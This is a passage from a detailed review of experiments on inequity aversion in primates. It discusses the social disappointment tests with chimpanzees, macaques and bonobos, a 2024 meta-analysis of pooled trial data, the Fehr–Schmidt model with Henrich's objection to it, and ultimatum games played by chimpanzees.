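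Other experiments have also failed to find a concern with equality in chimpanzees. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2017) found that nine chimpanzees tried to get as much food as they could whether or not a partner was present, while young children reacted to unequal shares only when one was. In *When given the opportunity, chimpanzees maximize personal gain*, Hopper, Lambeth and colleagues, including Brosnan (2013), gave eight pairs of chimpanzees a way to improve the food they received for trading. The animals used it to benefit themselves, not to even out the rewards. However, an animal that can get better food has little reason to refuse, so this result is compatible with an objection to getting less.

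Gorillas and orangutans have shown no clear reaction to unequal pay, but the Leipzig evidence is limited. The gorillas took part only in the 2006 experiment, which used free food and so was unlikely to produce a reaction. The orangutan result from the trading task comes from four females, whose responses were evenly split. These experiments give little reason to think that either species objects to unequal pay, but they don't rule it out.

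### Disappointment with the experimenter

*Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task* (Engelmann, Clift and colleagues, 2017) proposes that chimpanzees in these experiments object to how the experimenter treats them, not to what their neighbour gets.

If an animal objects because it feels let down by the person holding the grapes, its complaint isn't about inequality. Suppose that person gives cucumber to everyone in the room. An animal that cares about equality should accept its cucumber, since everyone was treated equally, but an animal that feels let down should object as much as it would if another animal had been given a grape.

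Engelmann and colleagues tested nine chimpanzees at Leipzig with an apparatus that could hand out food with or without a person. When the chimpanzee took a tool from a slot, one piece of food landed on a table and another fell into a trap out of reach. Putting the tool into a different hole opened a window to the food on the table. The subject always got the poor food this way, just after good food had landed on the table on its neighbour's side.

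For some of the chimpanzees, an experimenter sat at the apparatus and moved the food by hand. For the others, no people were in the room and the food seemed to drop by itself, though an experimenter outside was pulling ropes. Each animal had four sessions of 24 trials, two with a partner next door and two with the neighbouring room empty. In the empty-room sessions, the good food still landed on the table on the empty side.

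The three explanations predict different patterns of refusal across the four combinations.

| | Person, partner present | Person, no partner | Machine, partner present | Machine, no partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion predicts | more | fewer | more | fewer |
| Food disappointment predicts | same | same | same | same |
| Social disappointment predicts | more | more | fewer | fewer |
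| Chimpanzees' refusals | many | most | almost none | almost none |

The chimpanzees refused food 26.1% of the time when a person handed it out and 2.4% of the time when the machine did. Food disappointment can't easily explain this difference, because the same good food was visible in all four conditions. Inequity aversion can't easily explain it either, because the chimpanzees almost never refused when the machine gave a partner better food. When a person handed out the food, the chimpanzees refused more often without a partner than with one (p < 0.001).

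Chimpanzees might mind a neighbour's better food but protest only to someone who could do something about it, just as people complain about unequal pay to their employer. This defence of inequity aversion would explain why they accepted food from the machine, but not why they refused food from a person even more often when they had no neighbour.

Engelmann and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees refused food less often with a partner present because watching another chimpanzee eat creates competition for food and makes it harder to hold back. As in the capuchin experiments in Rome, this effect could hide any resentment of the partner's better food. Even if it did, the chimpanzees still refused food from a person when there was no other chimpanzee to envy.

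The researchers also considered whether the chimpanzees were simply trying to change the experimenter's behaviour. They thought this unlikely because the animals almost never begged and seldom protested openly. A chimpanzee that refused usually kept the tool or dropped it, and often went to sit in a corner. But quietly refusing to cooperate can also put pressure on a person who wants the trade to go ahead, so these observations don't rule out that explanation.

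The chimpanzee could also opt out by putting its tool into a separate box, which gave the same poor food. This let it reject the experimenter's offer and still eat. If refusals were a protest, one might expect the animals to use this box more often when a person was handing out the food. They did not (p = 0.26). Instead they rejected the offer by going without food altogether, which lost them more than using the box would have.

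In a 2017 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, Engelmann said the experiment suggested that chimpanzees do not compare their payoffs with those of others, but do form expectations about how a social partner will treat them. The anthropologist Dan Sperber went further in a comment on Cognition and Culture's *Do chimpanzees really care about equity?* (2017), calling the experiment strong evidence that inequity aversion does not explain refusals by chimpanzees "and other animals". That is a broad conclusion to draw from nine chimpanzees, especially since each was tested with only a person or only the machine. A few unusually stubborn animals in one group could have exaggerated the difference.

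### Does the neighbour matter after all?

Some of the earlier evidence is hard to reconcile with social disappointment. In the Texas control condition, the experimenter showed the chimpanzees a grape and then gave them carrot, which ought to be very disappointing. The females often refused, but the males refused significantly more when a partner was getting grapes than in this control.

If only the experimenter matters, it is also unclear why the relationship between the two animals should make a difference. Yet the newer group and the old group reacted differently in 2005. Radovanović and colleagues mention a later chimpanzee study in which pairs that had lived together longer refused less often under unequal pay, although closeness, measured by grooming and contact, had no effect. The evidence is inconsistent, however, because the males that reacted in Texas also came from groups that had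 been stable for more than 30 years.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the positive results. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review that argues for more continuity between human and ape cooperation, counts refusals by chimpanzees as evidence that these apes may respond to inequity.

An obvious way to separate the two explanations is to have a person give both animals poor food while keeping better food in view. Engelmann's experiment did not include this condition, but a similar experiment with 12 long-tailed macaques in Göttingen did (Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues, 2023, *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*). These monkeys are not skilled tool users, so they pulled a lever for their food. A person served seven of them and a machine served the other five.

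When the good food went to the partner's side, the macaques behaved much like the Leipzig chimpanzees. In a typical session with a person, they refused 16.7% of the food with a partner present and 25% without one. With the machine, the figures were 0% and 4.2%. They also pulled the lever faster with a partner present, as expected if another monkey's eating made them keener to eat.

Ten of the macaques were then tested with a partner who got the same poor food. The good food was still on display, so social disappointment predicts that monkeys served by a person would keep refusing. As inequity aversion predicts, they almost never refused, and it made no difference whether a person or the machine served them (p = 0.984).

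Titchener and colleagues suggest that the monkeys expected good food only after seeing the experimenter reach for it, which never happened when both animals got poor food. This could keep the social disappointment hypothesis viable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to distinguish from inequity aversion, because the partner's reward would affect what the monkey expects from the experimenter even if the monkey did not care how much its partner had.

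The control condition is less convincing because it came after all the other sessions, when two of the monkeys had died. The macaques might have got used to the poor food by then, although their refusals had not declined during the earlier sessions. The two that died, a male and a female, had both belonged to the group served by a person, in which males had refused much more often than females, so some of the drop in refusals could be due to the loss of a male that refused a lot.

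Titchener and colleagues concluded that more than one factor caused the monkeys' behaviour. Their data are still the best reason in these experiments to doubt that disappointment with a person fully explains the behaviour, at least in macaques.

### Bonobos

All five bonobos in the 2009 experiment refused more often when rewards were unequal, but the main analysis combined them with the chimpanzees and orangutans. Radovanović and colleagues repeated the token exchange task with six bonobos at Leipzig and pooled their results with the 2009 bonobo data. Two bonobos were in both experiments, so the combined analysis covered nine bonobos and 2,027 trials.

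The odds of a bonobo trading its token were 3.25 times higher under equal pay than under unequal pay (95% confidence interval about 2.2 to 4.8). Because bonobos rarely refused, this ratio corresponds to a small difference in how often they traded. For example, a bonobo that completed 97% of its trades under equal pay would complete about 91% under unequal pay. In the new experiment, the bonobos refused in only 57 of 1,138 trials, nearly always by keeping the token.

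The paper's text describes this result as stable, because the effect survived when the researchers left out each pair of animals in turn, but a figure caption describes it as unstable. The caption may be a mistake, since the text uses "unstable" for a different finding, that bonobos tolerated unequal pay better when their partner was a close grooming companion.

Even if the result was stable in this sense, leaving out one pair at a time is a weak check when a few individuals might be responsible for most of the effect. Bräuer and colleagues reported the first sessions of the 2009 experiment for four of the five bonobos, and two of them, Kuno and Yasa, accounted for 44 of the 46 refusals under unequal pay. Each bonobo belonged to several pairs, so dropping one pair would leave most of each animal's trials in the data. The statistical model also allowed bonobos to differ in how often they refused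 overall, but not in how strongly they reacted to unequal pay. It therefore probably overstates how confidently one can generalise from these nine animals to other bonobos.

Verspeek and Stevens (2023) found some support in a separate token experiment, in which bonobos refused more often when they got the poorer food. But as Radovanović and colleagues point out, that experiment could not rule out food or social disappointment as explanations.

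To deal with those explanations, Radovanović and colleagues repeated Engelmann's experiment with their six bonobos. A person served three of them and a machine served the other three. This time refusals were significantly more common when the machine gave better food to a partner than in each of the other three conditions. When a person handed out the food, a partner's presence did not increase refusals.

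The social disappointment hypothesis predicts nearly the opposite, since apes should not be disappointed in a machine. Only the result with the machine fits inequity aversion. The result with a person also conflicts with the team's own token experiment, in which a person handed out the food and the bonobos refused more often under unequal pay. Radovanović and colleagues wrote that they had no plausible explanation for this.

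Each group had only three bonobos, so the difference between person and machine might reflect differences between individual animals. The order of sessions might also have affected the machine group's results. When there was no partner, the apparatus at first failed to drop food on the empty side, and the researchers had to repeat those sessions. As a result, all three bonobos in the machine group had their sessions with a partner first. The faulty sessions gave very similar results, which makes it less likely that order explains the whole effect.

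The case for inequity aversion is therefore somewhat better for bonobos than for chimpanzees. Bräuer and colleagues suggested in 2009 that bonobos might be more sensitive to what others get because they are more tolerant and less driven by dominance. A real difference between the two species would complicate the argument for a shared inheritance, because they are each other's closest relatives and equally related to humans. It would mean that either chimpanzees lost the trait or humans and bonobos acquired it separately. Radovanović and colleagues lean towards separate evolution, but note that chimpanzees also cooperate a great deal, so the same pressures should have produced the trait in them too.

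## What do the pooled data show?

Most of the experiments on unequal pay tested 20 animals or fewer, and no laboratory keeps hundreds of capuchins or apes that know how to trade. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024), by Oded Ritov, Christoph Völter, Nichola Raihani and Jan Engelmann, therefore reanalysed pooled data from 23 studies, covering 60,430 trials with 302 animals of 18 species. Animals refused more often when someone had just handled a better food than the one they were offered. The reanalysis found no sign that it mattered whether a neighbour then got the better food.

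Engelmann, one of the four, had already entered the dispute by leading the Leipzig experiment on social disappointment. But Brosnan had co-written 12 of the 23 studies, so the data did not come mainly from sceptics.

### How the team coded the trials

Ritov and colleagues collected the original trial-by-trial records so that they could run the same test on all of them, whereas a conventional meta-analysis averages published results. They found 30 eligible studies and obtained data for 23. Only one of the seven missing studies had reported inequity aversion, so the missing data probably would not have changed the result. Of the 23 included studies, six had originally reported inequity aversion, five had reported it only in one sex or under some conditions, and 12 had not found it.

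The team used only trials in which the animal had to do something for its food, usually trading a token. This avoids Brosnan and de Waal's usual objection to negative results, that the animals got their food for free. In studies that varied the quality of the subject's own food, the team kept only the trials with poor food, where refusals are most likely.

The team coded each trial for inequity and for disappointment. A trial counted as inequity if a partner was present and got better food, or the same food for less work. It counted as disappointment if an experimenter handled better food than the subject was offered, no matter who got it, or if a partner ate better food that a machine had delivered. Grapes that just sat in a bowl did not count.

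| What happens in the trial | Inequity | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Both animals get cucumber, and nobody touches a grape | no | no |
| The partner gets a grape | yes | yes |
| The experimenter puts a grape in an empty cage | no | yes |
| The experimenter shows both animals a grape, then gives both cucumber | no | yes |

Both explanations fit a trial in which the partner gets a grape. Only the trials in the last two rows can distinguish between them, because those trials involve a better food that no partner receives.

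### Three comparisons

The team used logistic regression, which estimates how much a condition multiplies the odds of a refusal. An animal that refuses 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. If a condition multiplies those odds by 1.3, they become 1.3 to 9, a refusal rate of about 13%. The regression coefficient is the natural logarithm of the multiplier, so a coefficient of zero means no effect.

| Comparison | Coefficient (95% interval) | Odds multiplied by | Refusal rate, starting from 10% |
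|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity trials against all others | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | 1.3 (0.97 to 1.7) | 13% (10% to 16%) |
| Disappointment trials against all others | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.6) | 16% (11% to 22%) |
| Among disappointment trials, those with inequity against those without | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.4) | 10% (7% to 14%) |

The inequity comparison was the main test, which the team registered publicly before collecting the data. Its interval includes zero (p = 0.09). The result was similar when the team included only species with reported inequity aversion (0.200, interval −0.185 to 0.571). Choosing species by past positive results should favour finding an effect, so this null result is more informative than it may seem.

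But the comparison is between inequity trials and all other trials, including those in which a grape went into an empty cage. If animals also refuse rewards in those trials, the baseline refusal rate rises, and the effect of inequity looks smaller than it would in a comparison with equal-reward trials alone.

The coefficient for the disappointment comparison is significantly above zero (p = 0.03), but the disappointment trials include all those in which a partner got better food, so inequity could have caused some of the extra refusals. One result is significant and the other is not, but that does not show that disappointment matters more, because the two intervals overlap a great deal.

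The last comparison avoids both problems. It uses only trials in which the animal's attention had been drawn to a better food, and only studies that included some such trials in which no partner received that food, which leaves 17 studies and 244 animals. Giving the better food to a partner made almost no difference to the average odds of refusal. The team added this comparison and the one for disappointment after registering its plan, so both call for a little more caution than the first.

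In the pooled data, animals seem somewhat more likely to refuse poor food when a neighbour gets better food than when nobody handles better food, which gives some support to the first step of the argument from monkeys. The data give no support to the second step, that the animals refuse because of what the neighbour gets.

The data can't show which kind of disappointment is involved. In almost every trial with a better food, a person handled the food, and only two studies, with chimpanzees and long-tailed macaques, compared a person with a machine. The team also lacked the records to test whether animals were comparing their food with what they themselves had received earlier.

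### Failing to find an effect

The title of the meta-analysis is accurate, but readers can easily take "no evidence for" to mean "evidence against". *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* (2023) found that researchers in this field frequently make that mistake in their own papers, reporting a statistically non-significant result as if there had been no difference, most often in titles and abstracts.

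A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with zero effect, and they may also be compatible with a large one. For capuchins, five studies with 43 animals give a coefficient for inequity of 0.375, larger than the average for all species, with an interval from −0.294 to 0.979. A capuchin that normally refuses 10% of the time might therefore refuse anywhere from 8% to 23% of the time under inequity. The 2007 experiment by van Wolkenten and colleagues, in which refusals rose from about 10% to about 20%, is within that range. The rise from 5% to 40% in the original experiment is far outside it, though this comparison is rough because the model's baseline includes trials with grapes and no inequity.

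The effect of disappointment was not significant in capuchins either. Its coefficient was 0.980, with an interval from −0.295 to 2.324, so a refusal rate of 10% could change to anything between 8% and 53%. It would be inconsistent to conclude from these five studies that capuchins do not mind inequity but do feel disappointed. The studies included too few animals to rule out either response.

The 60,430 trials leave this much uncertainty because many of them come from the same animals, with about 200 trials per animal on average. The team's models accounted for this repetition by letting the effect of each condition differ between species, studies and individuals. This gives wider intervals than treating every trial as independent, but they represent the uncertainty more accurately.

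To argue that an effect is absent, researchers can choose the smallest effect that would matter and check whether the interval excludes it. Suppose that effect is a doubling of the odds of refusal, which would turn a 10% refusal rate into about 18%. Across all species, the interval for the average effect of inequity beyond that of disappointment ends at 1.4 times the odds, which excludes a doubling. For chimpanzees it ends at 1.9, which only just excludes a doubling. For capuchins, the species the debate began with, it extends to 2.3, so a doubling remains possible.

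The average for all species also cannot rule out a reaction in any one of them. The pool contained only five bonobos, for instance, so a real effect in bonobos would barely affect the average. Radovanović and colleagues did find a reaction in bonobos in a token experiment, but it came too late for the meta-analysis. The experiment also had no trials in which the experimenter handled better food without giving it to a partner, so it could not have contributed to the comparison that separates inequity from disappointment.

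Ritov said in a university announcement carried by Vet Candy's *Do animals get jealous like people* (2024), "If there is an effect, it's very weak," and added that it might appear only in very specific settings. That fairly describes the average across species, though the interval for capuchins also includes stronger effects.

### What the pool leaves out

The meta-analysis covers one type of experiment, in which one animal, paired with one partner, accepts or refuses what it is offered. The team excluded 13 studies because they measured something else. The excluded work includes all the research on dogs. Those studies usually count how many times a dog obeys a command before it gives up, and they have often reported inequity aversion. The team also left out experiments in which animals work together for food or judge fair and unfair experimenters.

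The pooled data also omit choice tasks. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* (Oberliessen and Kalenscher, 2019) describes one in which a rat chooses between two compartments of a maze. The rat gets one pellet in either, but its partner gets one pellet if the rat enters the first and three if it enters the second. Rats preferred the equal compartment when the partner was a live rat, and showed a weaker preference, or none, when it was a toy. This preference is weak evidence about fairness because the rat gives up nothing for it, but a test based on refusals could easily miss such a mild dislike of unequal outcomes.

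The pooled data also exclude group experiments. When Martínez and Brosnan tested capuchins in their social groups in 2025, the monkeys refused food over unequal rewards only very rarely. In the 2026 experiment by Martínez and colleagues, chimpanzees reacted more strongly to unequal rewards when their close associates were present. This effect might not show up in an experiment with one assigned partner if that partner was not a close associate.

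### Does it depend on the context?

Researchers who still think that some animals are inequity averse can reply that the reaction depends on the situation and the individual, so pooling the data hides it. Studies have linked the reaction to sex, age, rank, personality, how long two animals have lived together, how they are seated and how hungry they are. In a 2022 choice experiment, *Choices behind the veil of ignorance in Formosan macaques*, each extra kilogram of body weight was associated with about a 5% higher rate of choosing equal shares over getting less than another monkey. The heaviest decision-maker weighed about 8 kg more than the lightest, so an average over all of them would hide a large difference.

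Ritov and colleagues have a good answer for some of these factors. Hunger, or "poor" food that is still fairly tasty, should also reduce refusals caused by disappointment, so neither can explain why the pooled data show an effect of disappointment but not of inequity.

The factors also do not consistently work in the same direction. Among chimpanzees, a 2010 experiment found the reaction only in males, while one in 2014 found it only in females. Close companions made chimpanzees react more strongly in the 2026 group experiment, but bonobos seemed to tolerate unequal rewards better beside a close grooming partner. These differences may be real. But when researchers divide small samples by sex, rank and friendship, some subgroups will differ by chance, and such differences will often reverse from one experiment to the next. Researchers could test whether the differences are real by predicting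 which animals will react and then testing new ones.

### When pay is unequal only some of the time

Brosnan's group has tested one version of the context argument. In most earlier experiments, every trial in an unequal session was unequal. In the wild, a partner who usually shares might occasionally take the better piece, and it could be worth overlooking this to keep the partner. If so, animals should react only once unequal treatment becomes frequent enough.

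*Inconsistently inequitable outcomes do not lead to negative responses in non-human primates* (2026), by Simmons, Hopper and colleagues, including Brosnan, tested how primates respond when rewards are unequal only some of the time. The researchers gave the token exchange task to chimpanzees, capuchins, squirrel monkeys and owl monkeys, according to Петрова's *Обезьяны проигнорировали единичные случаи несправедливости* (2026), a news report in the Russian science magazine N + 1. The partner got better food in 25% of trials in some sessions and 50% in others. In earlier experiments, the same chimpanzees and capuchins had reacted both to unequal rewards and to getting less than they expected. The squirrel monkeys had reacted only to getting less than they expected, and the owl monkeys to neither.

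None of the four showed inequity aversion at either level. They seldom refused food, and they refused more often when alone than beside a partner. The researchers suggested that a companion might distract an animal from poor food or lessen its disappointment. The pattern of refusals was the opposite of what social comparison predicts, as it had been when a person served the chimpanzees at Leipzig and the macaques at Göttingen.

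The experiment is compatible with a threshold somewhere above 50%, but it does not show that one exists, because animals that never react to unequal rewards would behave the same way. The case for a threshold therefore depends on how one interprets the earlier experiments in which these chimpanzees and capuchins did react. A threshold for food disappointment would also fit the results, since a monkey that only occasionally gets the worse reward has less to be disappointed about.

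### Is refusal a good measure?

Simmons and colleagues also considered whether refusal might be a poor way to detect a reaction to inequity. Oberliessen and Kalenscher compare the token exchange task to the impunity game, an economic experiment in which one person divides some money and another can accept or reject a share. Only the person who rejects the share loses money. People often reject it anyway, but an animal's appetite might override a mild dislike of unequal rewards.

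An animal that accepts the food may not be indifferent to unequal treatment. *Anything for a cheerio*, a 2021 study of capuchins, points out that children who get less than a partner complain but carry on with the task. Dogs whose reward is worse than their partner's usually carry on too, but they show more signs of stress and look at the partner more. Brosnan adds that they afterwards spend less time with their partner and the experimenter.

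This is a reasonable defence against the null results, but it has limits. Refusal was sensitive enough to detect the effect of handling a better food, even though an animal gives up just as much by refusing out of disappointment as by refusing in objection to inequity. The measure also works in people. Ritov and colleagues cite two studies that used equivalent procedures with human adults and children and found an effect of social comparison beyond disappointment. If the animals have a similar reaction that refusals fail to detect, it must be weaker than their disappointment over food or expressed in some other way.

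Brosnan suggests using heat-sensitive cameras that record changes in facial temperature, eye tracking, and tests of hormones in saliva, which could show whether an animal notices or dislikes what is happening even while it goes on eating. These studies would still need the old control conditions, because a capuchin's stress hormones might rise just as much when the grape goes into an empty cage as when another monkey gets it.

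## Will primates give up food for an equal division?

A capuchin that refuses cucumber only makes the division more unequal. To test whether primates will give up food for an equal division, researchers therefore have to offer them a choice that also changes what the partner gets. In most such experiments, capuchins and apes have accepted nearly any food offered, though apes have refused more readily when they had an alternative.

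### The Fehr–Schmidt model

Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 paper, from which Brosnan and de Waal took their definition of inequity aversion, also contains the most influential model of it. For two people, the model gives each person's utility (how good the outcome is for them, all things considered) as

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here x is what the person gets and y is what the partner gets. "Max" means the larger of the two values in brackets, so each gap counts only when it is positive. If the partner has more, the person's utility falls by the gap times α, the envy weight. If the person has more, it falls by the gap times β, the guilt weight. Someone with an envy weight of 0.5 who gets 2 while a partner gets 8 has a utility of 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, which is lower than the 0 they would have if both got nothing.

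Fehr and Schmidt assumed that everyone minds being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also kept the guilt weight, β, below 1, because a person with a higher weight would throw away money just to reduce their own lead. To match the results of earlier bargaining experiments, they assumed that 30% of people have an envy weight of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1, and 10% have 4.

Later estimates are lower on average. In *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) combined 85 estimates from 26 articles and found an average envy weight of 0.43 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.62) and an average guilt weight of 0.29 (0.21 to 0.37). The estimates varied widely, and about a quarter of those for envy were zero or negative.

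### Henrich's objection

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich pointed out that this model predicts the opposite of what the capuchins did. Suppose a monkey values cucumber at 1 and a grape at 3, its envy weight is 1, and its partner already has a grape.

- If the monkey accepts the cucumber, its utility is 1 − 1 × (3 − 1) = −1.
- If it refuses, its utility is 0 − 1 × (3 − 0) = −3.

A monkey that refuses loses its cucumber and widens the gap from 2 to 3. If α is the weight it gives to envy, accepting gives 1 − 2α and refusing gives −3α. Accepting is therefore better by 1 + α for any positive α, and a more envious monkey loses more by refusing. Fletcher summarised the objection by saying that a monkey that wanted to reduce the inequity should have taken the cucumber.

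The model does explain refusals in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. Both get the proposed shares if the responder accepts and nothing otherwise. Someone offered 2 out of 10 gets a utility of 2 − 6α by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so the model predicts that anyone with an envy weight α above one third will reject the offer. Proposers usually offer 40 to 50%, and responders routinely reject offers below 20%.

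Even people may reject an unequal offer for reasons other than a wish for equality. When a responder rejects an 8/2 split, the proposer loses 8 and the responder only 2, so the responder could also be trying to do better than the proposer or to harm them. *Inequity aversion in dogs* cites evidence that spite drives some of children's rejections.

The best answer to Henrich comes from the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder rejects the offer. Rejecting 2 out of 10 leaves the responder with nothing and the proposer with 8. Oberliessen and Kalenscher noted that people often do this, although the model predicts that nobody will, by the same arithmetic as in the monkey's case. The model therefore fails for some human refusals too, and a refusal that increases inequality doesn't set capuchins apart from people.

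On this defence, refusal isn't evidence of a preference for more equal outcomes, because such a preference can't explain why people reject offers in the impunity game. The comparison is also imperfect. In the impunity game, the person who chooses the division gains from it, whereas in the capuchin experiment the experimenter chose the division and the neighbour gained. If a capuchin refuses for the same reason as an angry human responder, it should be angry at the experimenter, which is social disappointment.

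Refusal might also be a form of bargaining. A monkey that gives up one piece of cucumber loses 1, but if that persuades the experimenter to switch to grapes, it gains 2 on every later trade. With ten trades left, it could gain 20, so refusing is worth a try if it has more than a 5% chance of working. A monkey could refuse for this reason without caring about its neighbour, whose grapes would matter only as a sign that the experimenter has grapes to give. But the capuchins' refusals never got them a grape, and the monkeys with a grape-eating partner refused more as the session went on. A bargainer would probably learn that refusing didn't work, although 25 trades may be too few for that.

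### Capuchins that could change the division

Fletcher designed an experiment to avoid Henrich's objection, using drawers that Takimoto and colleagues had developed for an earlier capuchin study. Seven male capuchins chose between two drawers. Both gave the chooser one piece of food. One also gave one piece to a monkey on the opposite side, and the other gave that monkey three. In control trials there was no monkey on the opposite side.

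The monkeys chose the equal drawer more often than chance when a partner was present (p = 0.022), but had no preference when alone. Disappointment with the food can't explain the difference, because the chooser got the same amount from either drawer. Six of the seven monkeys favoured the equal drawer when they had a partner, but only one monkey's preference was significant on its own.

But choosing the equal division didn't reduce the capuchins' own food, so the experiment doesn't show that they would give up food for equality. It also couldn't separate a preference for equal shares from a preference for the partner getting less. An additional drawer that gave the partner nothing would have helped, because monkeys would avoid that drawer if they preferred equal shares but not if they preferred the partner to get less.

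In *Competing demands of prosociality and equity in monkeys*, Brosnan, Houser and colleagues (2010) gave capuchins a choice in which equality meant giving up food. They tested five pairs of females at Yerkes. A tray held one cup of food for each monkey, and only one of the two could pull it in. If she pulled, both ate, but if she did nothing for 15 seconds, the experimenter took all the food away.

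In the most important condition, the puller's cup held cucumber and the partner's held a grape. With the same values as before, pulling gives a utility of 1 − 2α and not pulling gives 0, so a monkey with an envy weight α above 0.5 should not pull. If capuchins refuse cucumber to reduce inequality, they should have been more willing to refuse it here than in 2003, because here refusing would have reduced the inequality. Instead, they pulled more often when a partner was there to get the grape than when they were alone.

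The monkeys lost this extra willingness to pull when the gap between the rewards became larger. In those conditions the puller got nothing and her partner got a grape, so a monkey that left the tray alone gave up no food, even though her behavior looks like inequity aversion.

McAuliffe, Chang and colleagues (2015), in *Capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella, show no evidence for inequity aversion*, modelled their task closely on experiments in which adults and young children sacrifice rewards to avoid unequal divisions. They tested capuchins with divisions that gave them either less or more than a partner. The monkeys' decisions depended only on the food they themselves were offered. Having a partner didn't even change how fast they decided, though a monkey that resented the division but wanted the food might have hesitated.

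### Chimpanzees as responders

The first ultimatum game with chimpanzees produced a similar result. In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) tested 11 chimpanzees at Leipzig with two sliding trays, each holding a dish of raisins for the proposer and another for the responder. The proposer chose a tray by pulling it halfway towards the cages. The responder could accept by pulling it the rest of the way, or reject by not pulling for a minute, in which case neither animal got anything.

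One tray always offered eight raisins to the proposer and two to the responder (8/2). The other tray differed between games.

| Division on the other tray | Proposers' choices of 8/2 | 8/2 offers that responders rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 75% | 5% |
| 2/8 | 87% | 7% |
| 8/2 | 100% | 11% |
| 10/0 | 54% | 14% |

Chimpanzee responders rejected 15 of the 166 offers of 8/2, or 9%. People playing the same four games reject 8/2 most often when the proposer could have offered 5/5, and hardly ever when the only alternative was 10/0. The chimpanzees tended to do the opposite, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

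The human pattern is also a problem for the basic Fehr–Schmidt model. An 8/2 division has the same utility in all four games, so the model can't explain why people reject it in one game and accept it in another. People seem to judge the proposer's intentions as well as the outcome, and Nunnari and Pozzi describe later versions of the model that add terms for intentions.

Jensen and colleagues checked that the chimpanzees understood the apparatus. In one test, a chimpanzee on its own had to choose the tray with more food on the partner's side, then go through a door to get it. The chimpanzees did better than chance, so they could see how much food a partner would get.

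Responders also accepted 14 of 25 offers of 10/0, which gave them nothing, and critics have emphasised this result most. Proctor, Williamson and colleagues (2013) argued in *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game* that an animal out to maximise its food would not accept such offers, so the chimpanzees may not have understood the task. But the responder got no raisins whether it accepted or rejected, so an animal that cared only about its own food had no reason to prefer either. An envious responder would have had a good reason to reject, since that took ten raisins away from the proposer and lost the responder none. If the chimpanzees understood the choice, their frequent acceptance is evidence against envy. They probably accepted some of these offers out of habit, since in another test they often pulled a rod even when it brought them no food.

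The responders also seldom seemed upset. Displays and tantrums occurred in fewer than 2% of trials, all of them by one animal in a single session. In an earlier experiment, the same chimpanzees had reacted that way 40% of the time when food was taken from them. They evidently minded losing food much more than being offered a small share.

In a 2012 study, Kaiser and colleagues tested whether theft would make responders less likely to accept an offer. Before making an offer, a chimpanzee or bonobo could steal some of its partner's grapes. Queen Mary University of London's *When it comes to food chimps only think of themselves* reported that the apes consistently stole. According to Bueno-Guerra, Völter and colleagues, in *Bargaining in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, the victims still never rejected an offer that left them with any food.

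According to Laursen, in *Some Are More Equal*, Brosnan suggested another reason why the chimpanzees in the 2007 experiment might have accepted poor offers, which was that they knew their partners. Jensen and colleagues had argued that familiarity should make fairness more likely, since experimenters who study people use anonymous, single-round games to reduce fair offers and rejections of unfair ones. That is true of people, but it doesn't show how chimpanzees treat familiar partners.

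A more practical objection is that the chimpanzees had to sit still for a minute to reject an offer. Smith and Silberberg found in 2010 that people who had to wait a long time to reject an offer also accepted most offers, apparently to get on to the next round. Bueno-Guerra and colleagues therefore shortened the wait to 15 seconds in an experiment with six chimpanzees in four pairings. The responders still accepted every offer above zero, and 58% of the offers that gave them nothing.

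These later offers were not very unfair, though. The proposer could choose 6/0 or one of four alternatives, the least generous of which were 6/3 and 5/3. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a responder should reject 6/3 only if its envy weight is above 1, and 5/3 only if it is above 1.5. In Fehr and Schmidt's original population, only the most envious tenth would reject either offer. Accepting 8/2, which any responder with an envy weight above one third should reject, is much stronger evidence that a responder doesn't care about the gap between the shares.

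### Did the responders know they could refuse?

Proctor and colleagues thought that the sliding trays were too complicated and that the sight of food might make chimpanzees grab whatever they could, so they used tokens. One token stood for an equal division of six banana slices (3/3) and the other for a 5/1 division in the proposer's favour. The proposer passed a token through the mesh to the responder, who could accept the offer by handing the token to the experimenter or reject it by keeping the token for 30 seconds.

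The researchers compared these choices with a preference test, in which the proposer gave the token straight to the experimenter, so the partner had no say. Six chimpanzees took part. Two of them, LA and SH, played both roles.

| Proposer and responder | Chose 3/3 in the preference test | Chose 3/3 in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| KT and GA | 13% | 58% |
| MS and RT | 17% | 67% |
| LA and SH | 0% | 71% |
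| SH and LA | 14% | 92% |

All four proposers chose the equal token significantly more often in the ultimatum game. Proctor and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees, like people, divide food more equally when they need a partner's cooperation. But no responder rejected an offer, and nobody had taught the responders that they could.

Interviewed for Yong's *Do chimpanzees care about fairness?* (2013), Jensen called the absence of rejections "a fatal flaw". The threat of rejection drives fair offers in the ultimatum game, and Jensen saw no evidence that Proctor's proposers or responders knew of this threat. The psychologist David Rand, who has used the game with people, also suspected that the chimpanzees hadn't understood its structure. Proctor replied that the lack of refusals made the result more striking, because the proposers had become fairer without experiencing one. Human adults who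 play a single round also anticipate rejection without having experienced it, but they know the rules. The chimpanzees would have had to work out for themselves that a responder could keep the token.

Henrich and Silk (2013) suggested in *Interpretative problems with chimpanzee ultimatum game* that the proposers were confused. They may have been reluctant to hand the more valuable token to another chimpanzee, or unsure what now determined their own reward. Either could have led them to choose the two tokens about equally often. In two of the three pairs, the proposer's choices were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Only LA and SH chose the equal token more often than chance.

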